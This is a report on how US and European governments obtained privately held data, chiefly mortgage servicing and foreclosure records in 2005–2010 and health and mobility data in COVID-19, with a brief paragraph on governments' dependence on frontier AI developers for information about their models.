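# Governments' reliance on privately held data in the 2008 and COVID-19 crises

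## What it means to depend on privately held data

During the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on information that private firms had recorded but governments had not. Mortgage companies knew which borrowers had stopped paying, hospitals knew how many beds were free, laboratories knew who had tested positive, and phone companies could tell how far people were still travelling. To get these records, officials had to buy them, ask for them, pay someone to gather them, or require firms by law to provide them. The method affected how soon officials could act and how much they could learn.

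Eurostat's *Empowering society by reusing privately held data for official statistics* (2022), the final report of an expert group, defines privately held data as data held by a business or civil society organisation and created mainly for the holder's own purposes, usually commercial ones. A slightly wider definition fits the two crises better. It covers records that a firm or other non-government body creates or controls and that a government can see only by buying them, asking for them, contracting for them or compelling the holder to share them. This includes a database that a contractor builds to fill a government order.

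Firms keep these records mostly because they need them to run the business. A company that collects mortgage payments has to know each month who has paid, but a government doesn't need this information until something goes wrong. In *The Incentives of Mortgage Servicers*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cordell, Dynan and colleagues (2008) estimated that 598,000 foreclosures began in the United States in the second quarter of 2008. They took foreclosure rates from a survey by the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade body, and applied them to an in-house estimate of the number of mortgages.

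The pandemic offers a similar example. Phone operators log the time of each call and the cell towers that carried it, chiefly for billing. Omaar (2022), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that these logs also show how people move. Official sources are much slower. Most censuses take place once a decade, and England's national travel survey asks about 16,000 people a year to fill in a seven-day diary. A health ministry could not have used either in March 2020 to learn whether people were staying at home that week.

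### Buying, asking, contracting and compelling

Buying a licence is the simplest arrangement. A data vendor, a company that gathers records from other firms, standardises them and sells access, already has a product and a price, so the buyer can start soon after signing. The price can be high. Omaar gives the example of air travel data, which is useful for tracing epidemics. IATA, the airlines' trade association, sells full origin-and-destination data on passengers for tens of thousands of dollars, and customers have to keep paying to stay current. Sabre, a company that collects data from the airlines, gives away annual totals between countries but charges for monthly ones. Buyers who can afford it get detailed data, but the seller keeps control, often by strictly limiting how the data can be used. The public may not learn of these purchases. In *Data for Sale*, Susha, de Wilde de Ligny and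 colleagues (2025) mapped who buys and sells data in the Netherlands and found that government bodies' reporting of their purchases seriously lacked transparency.

A firm may also share data voluntarily, out of public spirit, for its reputation or because it gets something in return. Many retailers let European statistical offices use their checkout scanner data, and Eurostat attributes this to their having fewer forms to fill in. Without that kind of benefit, negotiations are slow, and statisticians often wait more than a year, sometimes several, before they can explore even a first test file. The firm may still ask for money, and it may withdraw at any time; some have ended partnerships without giving a reason. One firm's cooperation can even discourage its competitors from taking part, which is a serious problem for a statistic that needs data from the whole sector.

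Firms have reasons for this reluctance. Omaar notes that rivals might learn from a phone company's data, and that customers might blame the company if a government used the data to justify a longer lockdown. An agreement therefore has to settle the legal basis, the purpose, who may see what, and the area and period covered. *The economics of Business-to-Government data sharing* (Martens and Duch Brown, 2020) suggests encouraging firms to share by paying them, giving them public credit, or lowering their costs and risks, for instance with a trusted intermediary. Omaar advises signing agreements well before anyone needs the data, which is sound but hard to do because few people know in advance which records will be valuable in the next emergency.

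When data is spread across thousands of organizations and none of them sells it, a government can hire a company to collect it, as the United States did for hospital capacity in 2020. The government has to pay for the work and go through procurement, and every hospital has to learn the contractor's system. In return, the government chooses the questions and therefore the level of detail. Its control depends on contract terms about who owns the collected data, who may publish it, and whether another firm can take over the system when the contract ends, and these are easy to neglect in a hurry. The contractor also has no authority over the organizations that hold the data. They report voluntarily or because a law or funding condition requires it, so a government often has to combine a contract with one of the other routes.

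A government has the most say over the terms when it can compel firms to share data. Statistical offices already oblige firms to answer surveys, and the Eurostat group wanted to extend the duty to privately held data wherever voluntary partnerships fail. It argued that a law would treat competitors alike and shorten negotiations, because the two sides would only have to agree on how to share the data. Under its proposal, holders would be paid nothing for the data themselves but would be compensated fairly for their costs. Eurostat has an interest in the proposal because its own statistics would benefit. Still, the group had members from Vodafone and Bayer, and its case against relying on goodwill alone draws on years of trying. Compulsion also has drawbacks. A legislature needs time to create the power if none exists, and a reporting duty covers only the items its drafters thought to list.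 Firms under such a duty have little reason to volunteer additional data that would help explain what they report.

### Access terms, delay and dependence

Comparing a mortgage file with a count of hospital beds takes measures that fit both, and three will do.

Access terms are the conditions on which a government gets data: the price, the legal basis, the level of detail, the permitted uses, whether the government may pass the data on, and whether the holder may stop providing them. They usually appear in the licence, agreement or statute. The level of detail is easy to underrate. If a state has 10,000 mortgages with newly reduced payments and 10,000 in arrears, aggregated data, meaning totals or averages for a group or area, cannot show whether these are the same mortgages. The government would need loan-level data, with one record per mortgage, to tell whether the reductions worked. Eurostat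 stresses that data need not leave the holder's premises, because the holder can run an agreed calculation and send only the result. This protects privacy, but the government must then rely on the holder's account of how it processed the data.

Delay is the time until usable data arrives, counted either from an event or from when a government first needs to know about it. Delay counted from the event is the age of the data. The paper by Cordell and colleagues, dated 8 September 2008, has foreclosure figures up to the end of June, so its latest numbers were ten weeks old. Delay counted from the first need also includes the time spent negotiating for access. An agency that negotiates for a year to get a weekly file has waited a year for the first one, however up to date the later ones are. In both cases, delay ends when staff can answer their question with the data, which may be long after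 somebody signs a contract or delivers a disk.

Dependence is the degree to which a government cannot replace, check or do without a private holder's data. Judging it means asking whether the same facts exist elsewhere and how long they would take to get, whether an independent source could expose an error, and which decisions would stall if the data stopped. A government may be more dependent in one of these respects than in another. Cordell and colleagues, for instance, used a single specialist firm's records of some 900 foreclosures to report that a foreclosure on a subprime loan lost more than half of the loan balance on average. They could compare this figure with Credit Suisse's estimate of about 55 per cent, and the two agree well enough, but both came from private companies, so the economists could check one company's figure only by relying on another's.

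At the end of 2007, sixteen firms handled the payments on 88 per cent of the subprime market. Because of this concentration, an agency would have had to deal with only sixteen companies, but if any large one had refused, the agency's data would have had a gap.

Depending on the holder of data differs from depending on the firm that collects or processes them. If the company that gathers hospital reports goes bankrupt, the hospitals still have their bed counts, and someone else can collect them again, though this would take some money and a difficult few weeks. If the hospitals stop reporting, no contractor can supply the numbers. The distinction blurs over time. A vendor that has spent ten years cleaning and matching other companies' files may own a history that those companies have thrown away or never kept in comparable form. The vendor is then, for practical purposes, the holder. A useful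 test is which records would survive if the firm closed.

### Who keeps the record of a mortgage

Many of the records that mattered in 2008 concerned American home loans, and the way these loans changed hands left the monthly records with private firms rather than any public authority.

A subprime loan is, loosely, a loan to a borrower with a poor credit history. Until the crisis, the lender, or originator, seldom kept such a loan for long. It sold a pool of them to an arranger, often an investment bank, which set up a trust, a legal entity designed so that the bankruptcy of the lender or the arranger would not affect the loans. The trust bought the pool with money it raised by issuing debt securities to investors such as pension funds, which then received the borrowers' payments. This process is called securitisation. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) report in *Understanding the Securitization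 of Subprime Mortgage Credit* that lenders made $600 billion of subprime loans in 2006, and that arrangers issued securities worth about 75 per cent of that amount. Both worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and they took even these totals from a trade publication.

The trust employs a servicer to collect payments, account for principal and interest, contact borrowers who fall behind and supervise foreclosures. For a subprime loan, the servicer typically earned half a per cent of the outstanding balance a year, or $2,000 over two years on a loan of $200,000. Cordell and colleagues observe that in many cases the servicer had not made the loan and owned no part of it. A contract known as the pooling and servicing agreement governs its duties to the investors. Each month the servicer sends the money, with an account of it, to the trustee, usually a bank, which administers the trust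 on the investors' behalf. A master servicer may check the servicer's figures before they reach the trustee. The monthly record of who has paid is a by-product of moving this money and goes to the same parties.

No regulator sits on that path. Bank supervisors oversee banks, and a securitised loan is no longer on a bank's balance sheet. Some were never on one, because several of the biggest subprime lenders were specialist companies that took no deposits. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, shareholder-owned companies that Congress had chartered to buy and guarantee mortgages, watched some loans more closely. They acted as master servicer for their own pools and told servicers in detail what to do with a late borrower. But subprime loans mostly went into private-label pools, which had no such guarantor. Supervisors had some leverage because banks owned the largest servicers, but a request to those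 banks would have produced no data from an independent servicer such as Ocwen.

### The two crises in outline

Trouble in subprime lending became clear in the first half of 2007, when dozens of specialist lenders failed. Ashcraft and Schuermann say this was largely because the lenders could not meet their creditors' demands for more collateral. Foreclosure starts rose from about 1.0 million in 2006 to 1.6 million in 2007. In June 2008 the HOPE NOW Alliance, an industry effort to reach struggling borrowers, issued guidelines on how quickly servicers should answer requests for help. IndyMac, a large lender and servicer, failed in July. The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 7 September. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and the Federal Reserve agreed to rescue the insurer AIG the next day. In February 2009 the new Obama administration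 announced a programme that would pay servicers to modify loans permanently so that borrowers could keep up with their payments.

The United States declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on 31 January 2020, and the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The CARES Act, the main American relief law, followed on 27 March. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mortgage Servicing and Selected Policy Issues*, it let many borrowers pause their mortgage payments for up to 360 days without technically being delinquent. A count of delinquent loans could therefore miss people who were paying nothing. The emergency, and some of the reporting powers that depended on it, lasted until 11 May 2023.

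Frontier AI is the last case because the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models hold most of the knowledge about what those models can do, and governments are again using requests, contracts and legislation to obtain it. Governments may depend on these companies even more than they did on mortgage servicers. A servicer must record payments to collect them, but an AI developer chooses many of the tests it runs, so some of the records a government would want do not exist unless the developer decides to create them.

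## Commercial mortgage databases and the Federal Reserve, 2005–2008

Servicers' monthly reports on securitised loans did not go to any regulator, but by 2005 data vendors were selling databases of them to banks, investors and the Federal Reserve. In June 2005 Fed economists used one of these databases to brief the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. They told the committee that most homeowners owed much less than their houses were worth, but the figures left out part of what many borrowers owed. How much this omission mattered is still debated.

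### What the vendors sold

First American LoanPerformance sold two loan-level databases. One covered the loans in private-label pools. *Nonprime Mortgages* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists among its suppliers the pools' trustees and administrators, the servicers, and the firms that issued and sold the securities. Records gave the loan's size, purpose, starting interest rate and loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the house), the borrower's credit score, the property's type and ZIP code, and whether the buyer meant to live there. The company then kept the balance and payment status up to date. The other database took similar records directly from participating servicers, so it also included loans that banks had kept and loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought.

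McDash Analytics, a competitor, also collected data from servicers, mainly the big banks. Its records go back to the 1990s and cover 50 to 70 per cent of the market, depending on the period. The coverage estimate comes from *Housing Finance Micro Data* (Gerardi, 2020), a talk by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta on what data the Fed had access to before the crisis and what it had acquired since.

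The pool database covered more than 90 per cent of the loans in private-label securities, according to *A Quarter Century of Mortgage Risk* (Davis, Larson and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These loans made up a large part of risky lending. Belsky and Richardson (2010), in *Understanding the Boom and Bust in Nonprime Mortgage Lending*, estimated that lenders securitised about eight in ten nonprime loans in 2005 and nine in ten by 2007. But private-label pools held only 9 to 14 per cent of all American mortgage debt. The servicer databases covered more of the market, but they lacked the loans of servicers that declined to contribute.

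Some fields that the databases did include were also incomplete. When Davis and colleagues used the CoreLogic and McDash files years later, they had to estimate the ratio of debt payments to income for half of the loans in private-label pools, and fill in about 35 per cent of the credit scores for loans that lenders had kept. The servicer files did not identify which loans were in private-label pools either, so the researchers had to work that out themselves.

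The government's own loan-level source was the data that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, a law meant to expose discrimination. The filings were free to the public and covered about 80 per cent of the mortgages made each year, including subprime ones. They recorded the borrower's income, race and sex, the loan's size and location, and, from 2004, whether its rates and fees were unusually high. They did not include credit scores, loan-to-value ratios or payment records, so officials could not use them to measure how many borrowers had fallen behind. The data came out once a year, nine months late, while private vendors updated theirs daily or monthly.

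GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that the private databases were available for a fee and that the provider could restrict how a customer used some of the data, but it gives no prices. Banks and investors used the pool database routinely, but its circulation among public bodies was much narrower. Gerardi names the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and "a few researchers". Vendors also withheld fields, such as the property address, that customers would have needed to join one database to another. GAO attributes this to competition and privacy. When its own analysts wanted to combine LoanPerformance records with the public filings, they had to use loan dates that the government does not release, and even then some records would not match. They checked the commercial data by reading the vendor's documentation, looking for implausible values and interviewing the vendor's staff.

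Federal regulators once planned to collect some of this data themselves. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Regulators Abandon Proposal Requiring Collection of Subprime Mortgage Data* reports that the council that coordinates the bank regulators proposed adding loans from "subprime programs" to banks' quarterly reports, citing concern for the banks' safety, but that the regulators then dropped the idea. The trade publisher's notice is undated and gives no reason for the decision. The plan would have been a modest gain. It applied only to insured deposit-takers, which excluded the specialist lenders that took no deposits, and a quarterly entry on a bank's lending would have been much less detailed than a monthly record of each loan.

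### The June 2005 briefing

Five Fed economists presented to the committee on 29 June 2005. Joshua Gallin, whose slides are in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005), spoke first. He compared house prices with rents and concluded that housing might be overvalued by as much as 20 per cent. He could not rule out further rapid gains or a rapid correction. Andreas Lehnert then discussed how a fall in prices would affect borrowers and lenders.

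*House Prices and Mortgage Finance* (Lehnert 2005) opened with a bar chart of loan-to-value ratios on outstanding mortgages. The chart combined LoanPerformance's servicer database with the Fed's national totals and an official house price index. Between September 2003 and March 2005, the share of borrowers who owed less than 70 per cent of their home's value rose from 56 to 64 per cent, while the share who owed 90 per cent or more fell from 7 to 4 per cent. Delay was not the problem, because the figures were only three months old.

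A second chart showed how many borrowers would have negative equity, owing more than the house was worth, after price falls of different sizes. For a 30 per cent fall, the share was about 43 per cent on the 2003 figures and 35 per cent on the 2005 figures. These numbers follow almost directly from the loan-to-value ratios in the first chart. If 64 per cent of borrowers owe less than 70 per cent of the value, then 36 per cent owe more, and a 30 per cent fall puts nearly all of those in negative equity. Any error in the ratios therefore carried over into the estimates.

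Using LoanPerformance's pool database, Lehnert also looked at interest-only mortgages, on which the borrower repays none of the principal in the early years. Such debt in private pools had risen from $54 billion to $296 billion in two years, but this was only 3.6 per cent of the $8.3 trillion in total mortgage debt. One slide described the pools as "exceptionally transparent", though another stated that some households were very highly leveraged, meaning that they had borrowed a great deal relative to what they owned. In his prepared remarks, Lehnert judged that in a large price drop the national mortgage system "might bend, but will likely not break".

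Some at the meeting were less comfortable than the staff. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, called the building and price rises in parts of coastal Florida unsustainable, according to the transcript quoted in *The FOMC Debates the Housing Bubble in 2005* (Calculated Risk, 2011). The minutes the Fed published in 2005 included the staff's reassurance that loan-to-value ratios had fallen (Federal Reserve, 2005), but the Fed did not release the transcript until January 2011.

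### What the figures left out

The chart included only first mortgages. During the boom many buyers took out two loans at once, typically one for 80 per cent of the price and a second, known as a piggyback loan, for some or all of the rest. If the borrower defaulted, the first lender had first claim on the proceeds from selling the home.

Suppose a buyer finances a $200,000 house with a first loan of $160,000 and a second of $40,000. A database that covers only first loans would show a loan-to-value ratio of 80 per cent, but the true ratio is 100 per cent. If the price of the house then falls by 10 per cent, to $180,000, the ratio in the database rises to 89 per cent and the true ratio to 111 per cent. The owner appears to have $20,000 of equity but owes $20,000 more than the house is worth. Someone relying on the database would expect the owner to keep positive equity through any fall of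 less than 20 per cent, when even the smallest fall makes it negative.

Edward Glaeser, Joshua Gottlieb and Joseph Gyourko later measured how common this was, using purchases in 89 metropolitan areas and counting up to three mortgages on each house. The following numbers come from their figures for 1998 to 2008, as reproduced by Gerardi. The 75th percentile is the ratio that a quarter of buyers reached or exceeded.

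| Year of purchase | Median, first loan only | Median, all loans | 75th percentile, first loan only | 75th percentile, all loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 80% | 85% | 95% | 96% |
| 2003 | 80% | 82% | 94% | 96% |
| 2004 | 80% | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| 2005 | 80% | 86% | 80% | 99% |
| 2006 | 80% | 90% | 80% | 100% |

Counting only first loans distorts the trend in loan-to-value ratios more than their level. On first loans alone, the 75th percentile fell by 15 points between 2002 and 2005, which would suggest that buyers were becoming more cautious. With every loan included, it rose by three points, because many buyers were still borrowing 95 per cent or more of the price but now used two loans to do it. Including every loan affects the averages less, raising the 2005 mean from 65 to 71 per cent. These ratios were measured at purchase, whereas the Fed's chart covered all outstanding mortgages,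 including those of people who had bought years earlier and gained from rising prices. The table therefore shows the direction of the chart's error but not its size.

LoanPerformance's pool database had a place for second loans, but the reporting was patchy. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) suggest in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* that when a different company made the second loan, the first lender might fail to report it and the second might not report at all. Home equity lines of credit, which let an owner borrow as needed, seem never to have appeared in the database. The United States also had no national register of claims on properties, which might have filled the gap.

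The same researchers found signs of the missing loans in the default figures. About 16 per cent of subprime loans had a recorded ratio of exactly 80 per cent. These loans defaulted substantially more often than loans just below or just above 80 per cent, although one would expect their default rate to fall between the two. Most likely, many of these borrowers had a second loan that investors could not easily see. The borrowers paid no higher interest rate to offset the added risk, though lenders may have charged them higher upfront fees, which the data do not include.

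Refinancing caused a separate error. An owner who owes $120,000 on a house that has risen in value to $200,000 appears to have a loan-to-value ratio of 60 per cent. If the owner replaces the loan with one for $160,000 and spends the difference, the ratio is 80 per cent. Owners did this on a huge scale during the boom, and Gerardi says the June chart did not account for it.

The reassurance about interest-only loans failed for a different reason. Lehnert's figure of 3.6 per cent counted only the interest-only loans in private pools. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of new lending during the boom, were also buying more of these loans, but the Fed had no data that showed it. Gerardi later charted those purchases using McDash data, which came from servicers. The servicers therefore had the records, as did Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

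### Missing data or misjudged risk

In a 2020 talk, Gerardi concluded that a shortage of good loan-level data led policymakers to believe, falsely, that the mortgage market could withstand a fall in house prices. His 2008 paper with Shane Sherlund, Paul Willen and Lehnert, who had given the briefing, offers a different explanation. The paper is about investors and analysts, while the talk is about officials, but both groups used much the same commercial data. The paper is therefore a fair test of how much anyone could have learned from those data.

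The paper splits the rise in foreclosures into two factors using the equation df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt, where f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The first factor, df/dp, is how sharply foreclosures respond to a change in prices, and the second, dp/dt, is how fast prices change. A forecaster could misjudge either, but poor data about borrowers' debts would mostly affect estimates of the first.

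To find out whether an analyst in 2005 could have estimated that response in time, the researchers used only data up to the end of 2004. They fitted the kind of model the industry used, which estimates the chance that a borrower defaults in the next month or quarter. One set of estimates came from LoanPerformance's pool data, which had little on loans made before 1999 and so almost nothing on how subprime borrowers behave when house prices fall. The other came from Massachusetts property records that the Warren Group had compiled since the late 1980s. House prices in the state fell by more than 20 per cent between 1988 and 1992, so these records included a slump.

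The Massachusetts records had the further advantage of following each owner's whole time in a house rather than each loan. A borrower who refinanced twice and then defaulted would appear in a loan database as two repaid loans and one default, but in the ownership data as a single foreclosure. Models based on individual loans therefore predicted a smaller rise in foreclosures. Still, a researcher who knew the future path of house prices would have forecast a large increase from 2007 with the data then available. Even a model fitted only to the boom years of 2000 to 2004, when hardly any owner had negative equity, gave a similar curve when the researchers extended it to falling prices, though this result depended partly on the mathematical form they had chosen.

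The models often predicted too few defaults, and the researchers could not tell whether lending standards had slipped in ways the data did not capture or whether their equation was wrong. In Massachusetts data up to 2004, a buyer who used a subprime lender was 3.4 times as likely to face foreclosure as one who used a prime lender, but with data up to the end of 2007 the figure was 7.3.

Analysts' reports from the time fit less well with the missing-data account. In August 2005 a large investment bank estimated that a typical pool of that year's subprime loans would lose 17 per cent if house prices fell by 5 per cent over the life of the deal. Three years later, market prices implied losses of 18.3 per cent. The bank was almost exactly right about how defaults would respond to house prices, but it gave the fall in prices only a 5 per cent chance, and perfect records of second mortgages would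 not have changed that probability. A 5 per cent chance of the scenario adds less than one percentage point to the expected loss, while a 30 per cent chance would have added about five.

The June briefing supports the same reading. Its flawed chart implied that a 30 per cent fall in house prices would leave about one borrower in three under water. Gerardi puts the fall that followed at more than 30 per cent in two years. The committee therefore had a serious estimate, though one that was too low, of the damage from a fall like the one that came. Lehnert, who described such a drop as historically unprecedented, still expected the system to hold.

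Better data would have mattered most for judging smaller falls in house prices. Only 4 per cent of borrowers on the chart owed 90 per cent or more of their home's value, so a 10 per cent fall would have seemed to put few people under water. In fact, it would have caught everyone who had recently bought with a piggyback loan for the full price. Complete figures would also have shown a worrying trend instead of a reassuring one. Officials might then have taken the danger seriously sooner, but this does not mean that they could not have known about it. Public registries held records of the second loans. In the Massachusetts files, the median buyer's combined borrowing rose from 82 per cent of the price in 2002 to 90 per cent in 2005. Vendors eventually compiled such records for nearly every county in the country, but nobody had assembled them for the Fed's June briefing.

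Missing data mattered more for the question of who would bear the losses. Gerardi cites work by Larry Cordell, Greg Feldberg and Danielle Sass on collateralised debt obligations, which banks built from other securities, in this case the riskier slices of subprime pools. Top-rated securities backed directly by subprime mortgages lost less than 1 per cent of their principal, about $5 billion. Top-rated obligations built from the lower-rated slices lost 80 per cent, or $325 billion, and much of that fell on the largest banks. A vendor called Intex sells the rules for how each of these securities divides its payments and losses. Gerardi argues that the Fed could have identified the danger much better with these data. His case is more persuasive here than for house equity, because officials could not have learned which banks held the losses from even an accurate forecast of house prices.

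### What the Fed acquired afterwards

In 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia set up a group called Risk Assessment Data Analysis and Research, or RADAR, to find and supply better data on consumer lending for the whole Federal Reserve System. By 2020 it had 16 large datasets, including McDash's servicer records and the property files of CoreLogic, which by then also sold the LoanPerformance databases. The property files list every mortgage on a house, including piggyback loans and credit lines, so they directly address the fault in the June chart.

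The Fed also obtained a panel from Equifax, a credit bureau, with quarterly data from 1999 on a random 5 per cent of Americans with a credit history and other members of their households. Because it tracks people rather than loans, it shows each person's first and second mortgages, car loans and credit cards together. It lacks house values, however, so it cannot show on its own whether someone owes more than their home is worth. RADAR used the panel to build loss models for the Fed's first bank stress test in 2009. The test found 10 of the 19 largest banks short of capital and led to infusions of $75 billion.

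Since 2012 the Fed has also required the largest banks to file monthly data on their mortgages, home equity loans and credit cards, on a form called the Y-14M. In January 2019, 29 bank holding companies reported their first mortgages, and the form covered about 21 million of these loans and 6 million home equity loans. A separate file of addresses makes it possible to match first and second loans on the same house, a link that commercial vendors had refused to sell. Congress also ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to disclose data in 2008, but their public loan-level files did not appear until 2013, and the first versions left out interest-only loans. In April 2021 the two companies finally released files covering about 95 per cent of the loans they had acquired since 2000.

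The Y-14M is the only one of these Fed sources that comes directly from the firms that hold the records, which are required to report. It covers large banks and starts in 2012, so the Fed still needs other sources for smaller lenders and for the boom. The Equifax panel and the servicer, property and securities files in RADAR's collection all depend on private vendors. Other federal researchers also rely on vendors. When Davis and colleagues revised their history of mortgage risk in February 2022, they used the regulator's own files, which covered every loan that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought. They relied on CoreLogic for private-label pools. For loans that banks had kept, they needed both CoreLogic's servicer file and McDash, then owned by Black Knight, because each vendor had signed up a different set of servicers.

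## Counting foreclosures and loan modifications, 2007–2010

By mid-2007 many subprime borrowers had stopped paying, and officials wanted to know what servicers were doing about it. A servicer could give the borrower some months to catch up (a payment plan), make a lasting change to the interest rate or other terms (a loan modification), let the owner sell the house for less than the debt, or foreclose. The industry calls the alternatives to foreclosure "loss mitigation". No public body kept a record of these decisions for the whole market. Over the next year state officials asked servicers for figures, an industry alliance published its own, and a federal regulator ordered nine banks to hand over theirs, but the results differed widely.

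### The states' request

In the summer of 2007, several state attorneys general and bank supervisors began to fear an "avalanche" of foreclosures. They formed the State Foreclosure Prevention Working Group and met with the 20 largest subprime servicers, most of which agreed that avoiding foreclosure often made sense for both the investor and the borrower. But the servicers' accounts of their efforts did not match what borrowers and non-profit advisers were telling the group. Swanson reports in *"Foreclosure Avalanche" Prompts Servicer Survey*, which covers the group's first press conference, that Mark Pearce, North Carolina's deputy commissioner of banks, gave this discrepancy as the reason for collecting figures directly.

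The group drew up a monthly form with common definitions, so that "repayment plan" would mean the same thing at every company. Thirteen of the 20 servicers filled it in, and they handled about 57 per cent of the subprime market. Six others had refused or were still negotiating over confidentiality when the first results came out. Chase and Wells Fargo declined on the advice of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, and the OCC would not change its advice. Chase and Washington Mutual also cited their membership of HOPE NOW, the industry alliance. The states depended on voluntary cooperation, so they could not easily overcome a refusal that a federal regulator supported.

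The first report came out on 7 February 2008 with figures for October 2007. It found that seven in ten seriously delinquent borrowers were not on track for any kind of loss mitigation. The second, the State Foreclosure Prevention Working Group's *Analysis of Subprime Mortgage Servicing Performance* (2008), followed in April with figures up to January. Servicers had 56 per cent more loan modifications in process in January than in October, but the number of borrowers in trouble had also grown. About a quarter of loans at least 60 days late were in some form of loss mitigation in both months.

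Many subprime loans had a low starter rate that rose, or "reset", after two or three years. The group found that only about 3 per cent of delinquent loans had become delinquent as a direct result of a first reset, which helped to correct a common belief about the causes of default. An industry plan aimed to help borrowers by freezing starter rates before the increase. Of the loans due to reset in the third quarter of 2009, however, 28.5 per cent were already behind in January 2008, so a freeze for borrowers who were still up to date would not have helped those borrowers who had fallen behind.

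The group also concluded, on weaker evidence, that homeowners had prevented more foreclosures than servicers had. Servicers had reported closing 205,270 cases in October and had classified 73 per cent of them as reinstatements, in which the borrower catches up on missed payments. After publication several servicers revised their data, in some cases because they now understood the definitions better, and the number of reinstatements fell sharply. In January reinstatements made up 24 per cent of closed cases. The group received company totals rather than loan-level data, so it had no individual records to check for such errors.

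The second report separated cases in process from cases closed. The number of cases servicers closed in January was less than 40 per cent of the number in process a month earlier. Servicers told the states that borrowers failed to return documents, while borrowers and counsellors complained that servicers lost them. Modifications were 53 per cent of the cases in process but only 27 per cent of those closed, so counting cases in process would have overstated how many borrowers got modifications.

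On the day of the first report, a reporter pointed out that HOPE NOW had just announced nearly the opposite result, that servicers were reaching 70 per cent of delinquent homeowners. The state officials declined to comment because they had not seen the alliance's data. Both numbers could have been correct, since a servicer can reach a borrower by telephone without offering anything. The chairman of the Mortgage Bankers Association said that both sets of figures showed lenders increasingly helping people who had fallen behind, according to the trade news site HousingWire.

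### The OCC's order

The OCC had been working on its own data collection since late 2007, according to the deputy comptroller in charge of it (Evers 2009, *Testimony of Joseph H. Evers*). It discussed the plan with the banks on 7 February 2008, the day the states published their first report. On 29 February it ordered the nine largest national bank servicers to submit 64 data elements for every first mortgage each month, within 30 days of the month's end.

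The nine banks serviced more than 23 million loans, worth $3.8 trillion, or about 40 per cent of all American mortgages. Other parties, mostly investors in securitised pools, owned roughly 90 per cent of these mortgages, but the OCC could still get data on the loans from the banks.

The OCC also worked with the industry. When it announced the order, the OCC (2008) said that it had shared its draft definitions with HOPE NOW and that each had adjusted its definitions to fit the other's. Banks could send their files directly or through the company that gathered data for HOPE NOW. The OCC hired a vendor to check and store the data. *Foreclosure Crisis* (2009), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to oversee the 2008 bank rescue, identifies the vendor as McDash. The Federal Reserve already used McDash's servicer database.

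Under the contract, the OCC decided what the banks had to report and kept ownership and control of the data, unlike in an ordinary subscription to McDash's database. It relied on McDash only for processing, because the banks kept the original records.

The first results came out on 11 June, 103 days after the order, and ran to the end of March, so the newest figures were about ten weeks old. The OCC could issue the order quickly because it already had authority over the banks and needed no new law. Improving the quality of the data took longer. The banks had supplied data for October to February on a "best-efforts" basis, and about a fifth of the loans came without a credit score. The OCC compared the files with the banks' quarterly financial reports, and Evers says some servicers had to resubmit data that failed its checks.

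### One million borrowers or 167,000

HOPE NOW claimed that lenders helped more than one million borrowers between October 2007 and March 2008, and Bush administration officials cited the number as proof that assistance was working. HousingWire (2008) wrote that the OCC had counted only 167,000 for the same period in its new report, and an analyst told the site that one of the two figures had to be wrong.

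Faith Schwartz, HOPE NOW's executive director, replied that the OCC's data came from nine banks and the alliance's from more servicers, so the two would "not match exactly". HousingWire was not persuaded. Coverage alone could not explain such a difference. If the nine banks, which had 40 per cent of all mortgages, had been typical, their 167,000 would have implied about 420,000 nationally, less than half of HOPE NOW's total.

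HOPE NOW was adding up six months of help, so its total is better compared with the number of new payment plans and modifications than with the 167,000 in place at the end of March. That figure, given as 166,879 in the first *Mortgage Metrics Report* (OCC, 2008), leaves out borrowers whose help had already ended, such as someone on a plan from November to February. The nine banks reported 254,240 new plans and modifications from November to March. The OCC could identify new ones only by comparing each month with the month before, so it had no figure for October. Adding October at the average monthly rate brings the total to about 305,000.

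The nine banks also serviced 40 per cent of all mortgages but only 25 per cent of subprime ones, whose borrowers most often needed help. Subprime loans accounted for 43 per cent of the banks' new plans and modifications. These shares imply that the banks serviced about 42 per cent of all other mortgages. Scaling up the two groups separately gives a much higher national total than scaling them up together.

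| Starting figure | Share of the market assumed | Implied national total |
|---|---|---|
| 166,879 plans and modifications in place at the end of March | 40% of all loans | 417,000 |
| 254,240 new ones, November to March | 40% of all loans | 636,000 |
| About 305,000 new ones, with October estimated | 40% of all loans | 763,000 |
| About 305,000 new ones, with October estimated | 25% of subprime, 42% of other loans | 940,000 |

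The last row is close to HOPE NOW's million, but it is only a rough estimate. The OCC warned against extrapolating from its nine banks because their loans differed from the market's in several ways. An unknown number of the loans without credit scores were subprime. A borrower who got a modification after a payment plan failed would count twice. Even so, Schwartz's reply was better than it sounded, because differences in coverage and the confusion between help in place and help given over time could explain most of the gap.

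This does not prove that HOPE NOW was right. John Dugan, the Comptroller of the Currency, complained that some servicers counted any contact with a borrower about relief as loss mitigation in process, while others counted nothing until a plan was in force. The states' figures on closed cases show how large a difference that could make. Dugan also said that almost nobody had rigorously checked the industry's data for consistency and completeness. An official who doubted the total of one million could not remove the telephone calls from it, whereas an examiner with the OCC's file could check the individual loans.

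The OCC (2008) gave three reasons why its results might differ from others: it had used individual loan records, its banks' loans were not typical, and it had set standard definitions. The banks' atypical loans probably explain another disagreement, over loan modifications. HOPE NOW had reported that modifications made up 49 per cent of subprime workouts in March, whereas the OCC found more than four payment plans for every modification. The OCC's ratio, however, covered all the help in place, on every kind of loan. In March, modifications made up 28 per cent of the banks' new arrangements for subprime borrowers.

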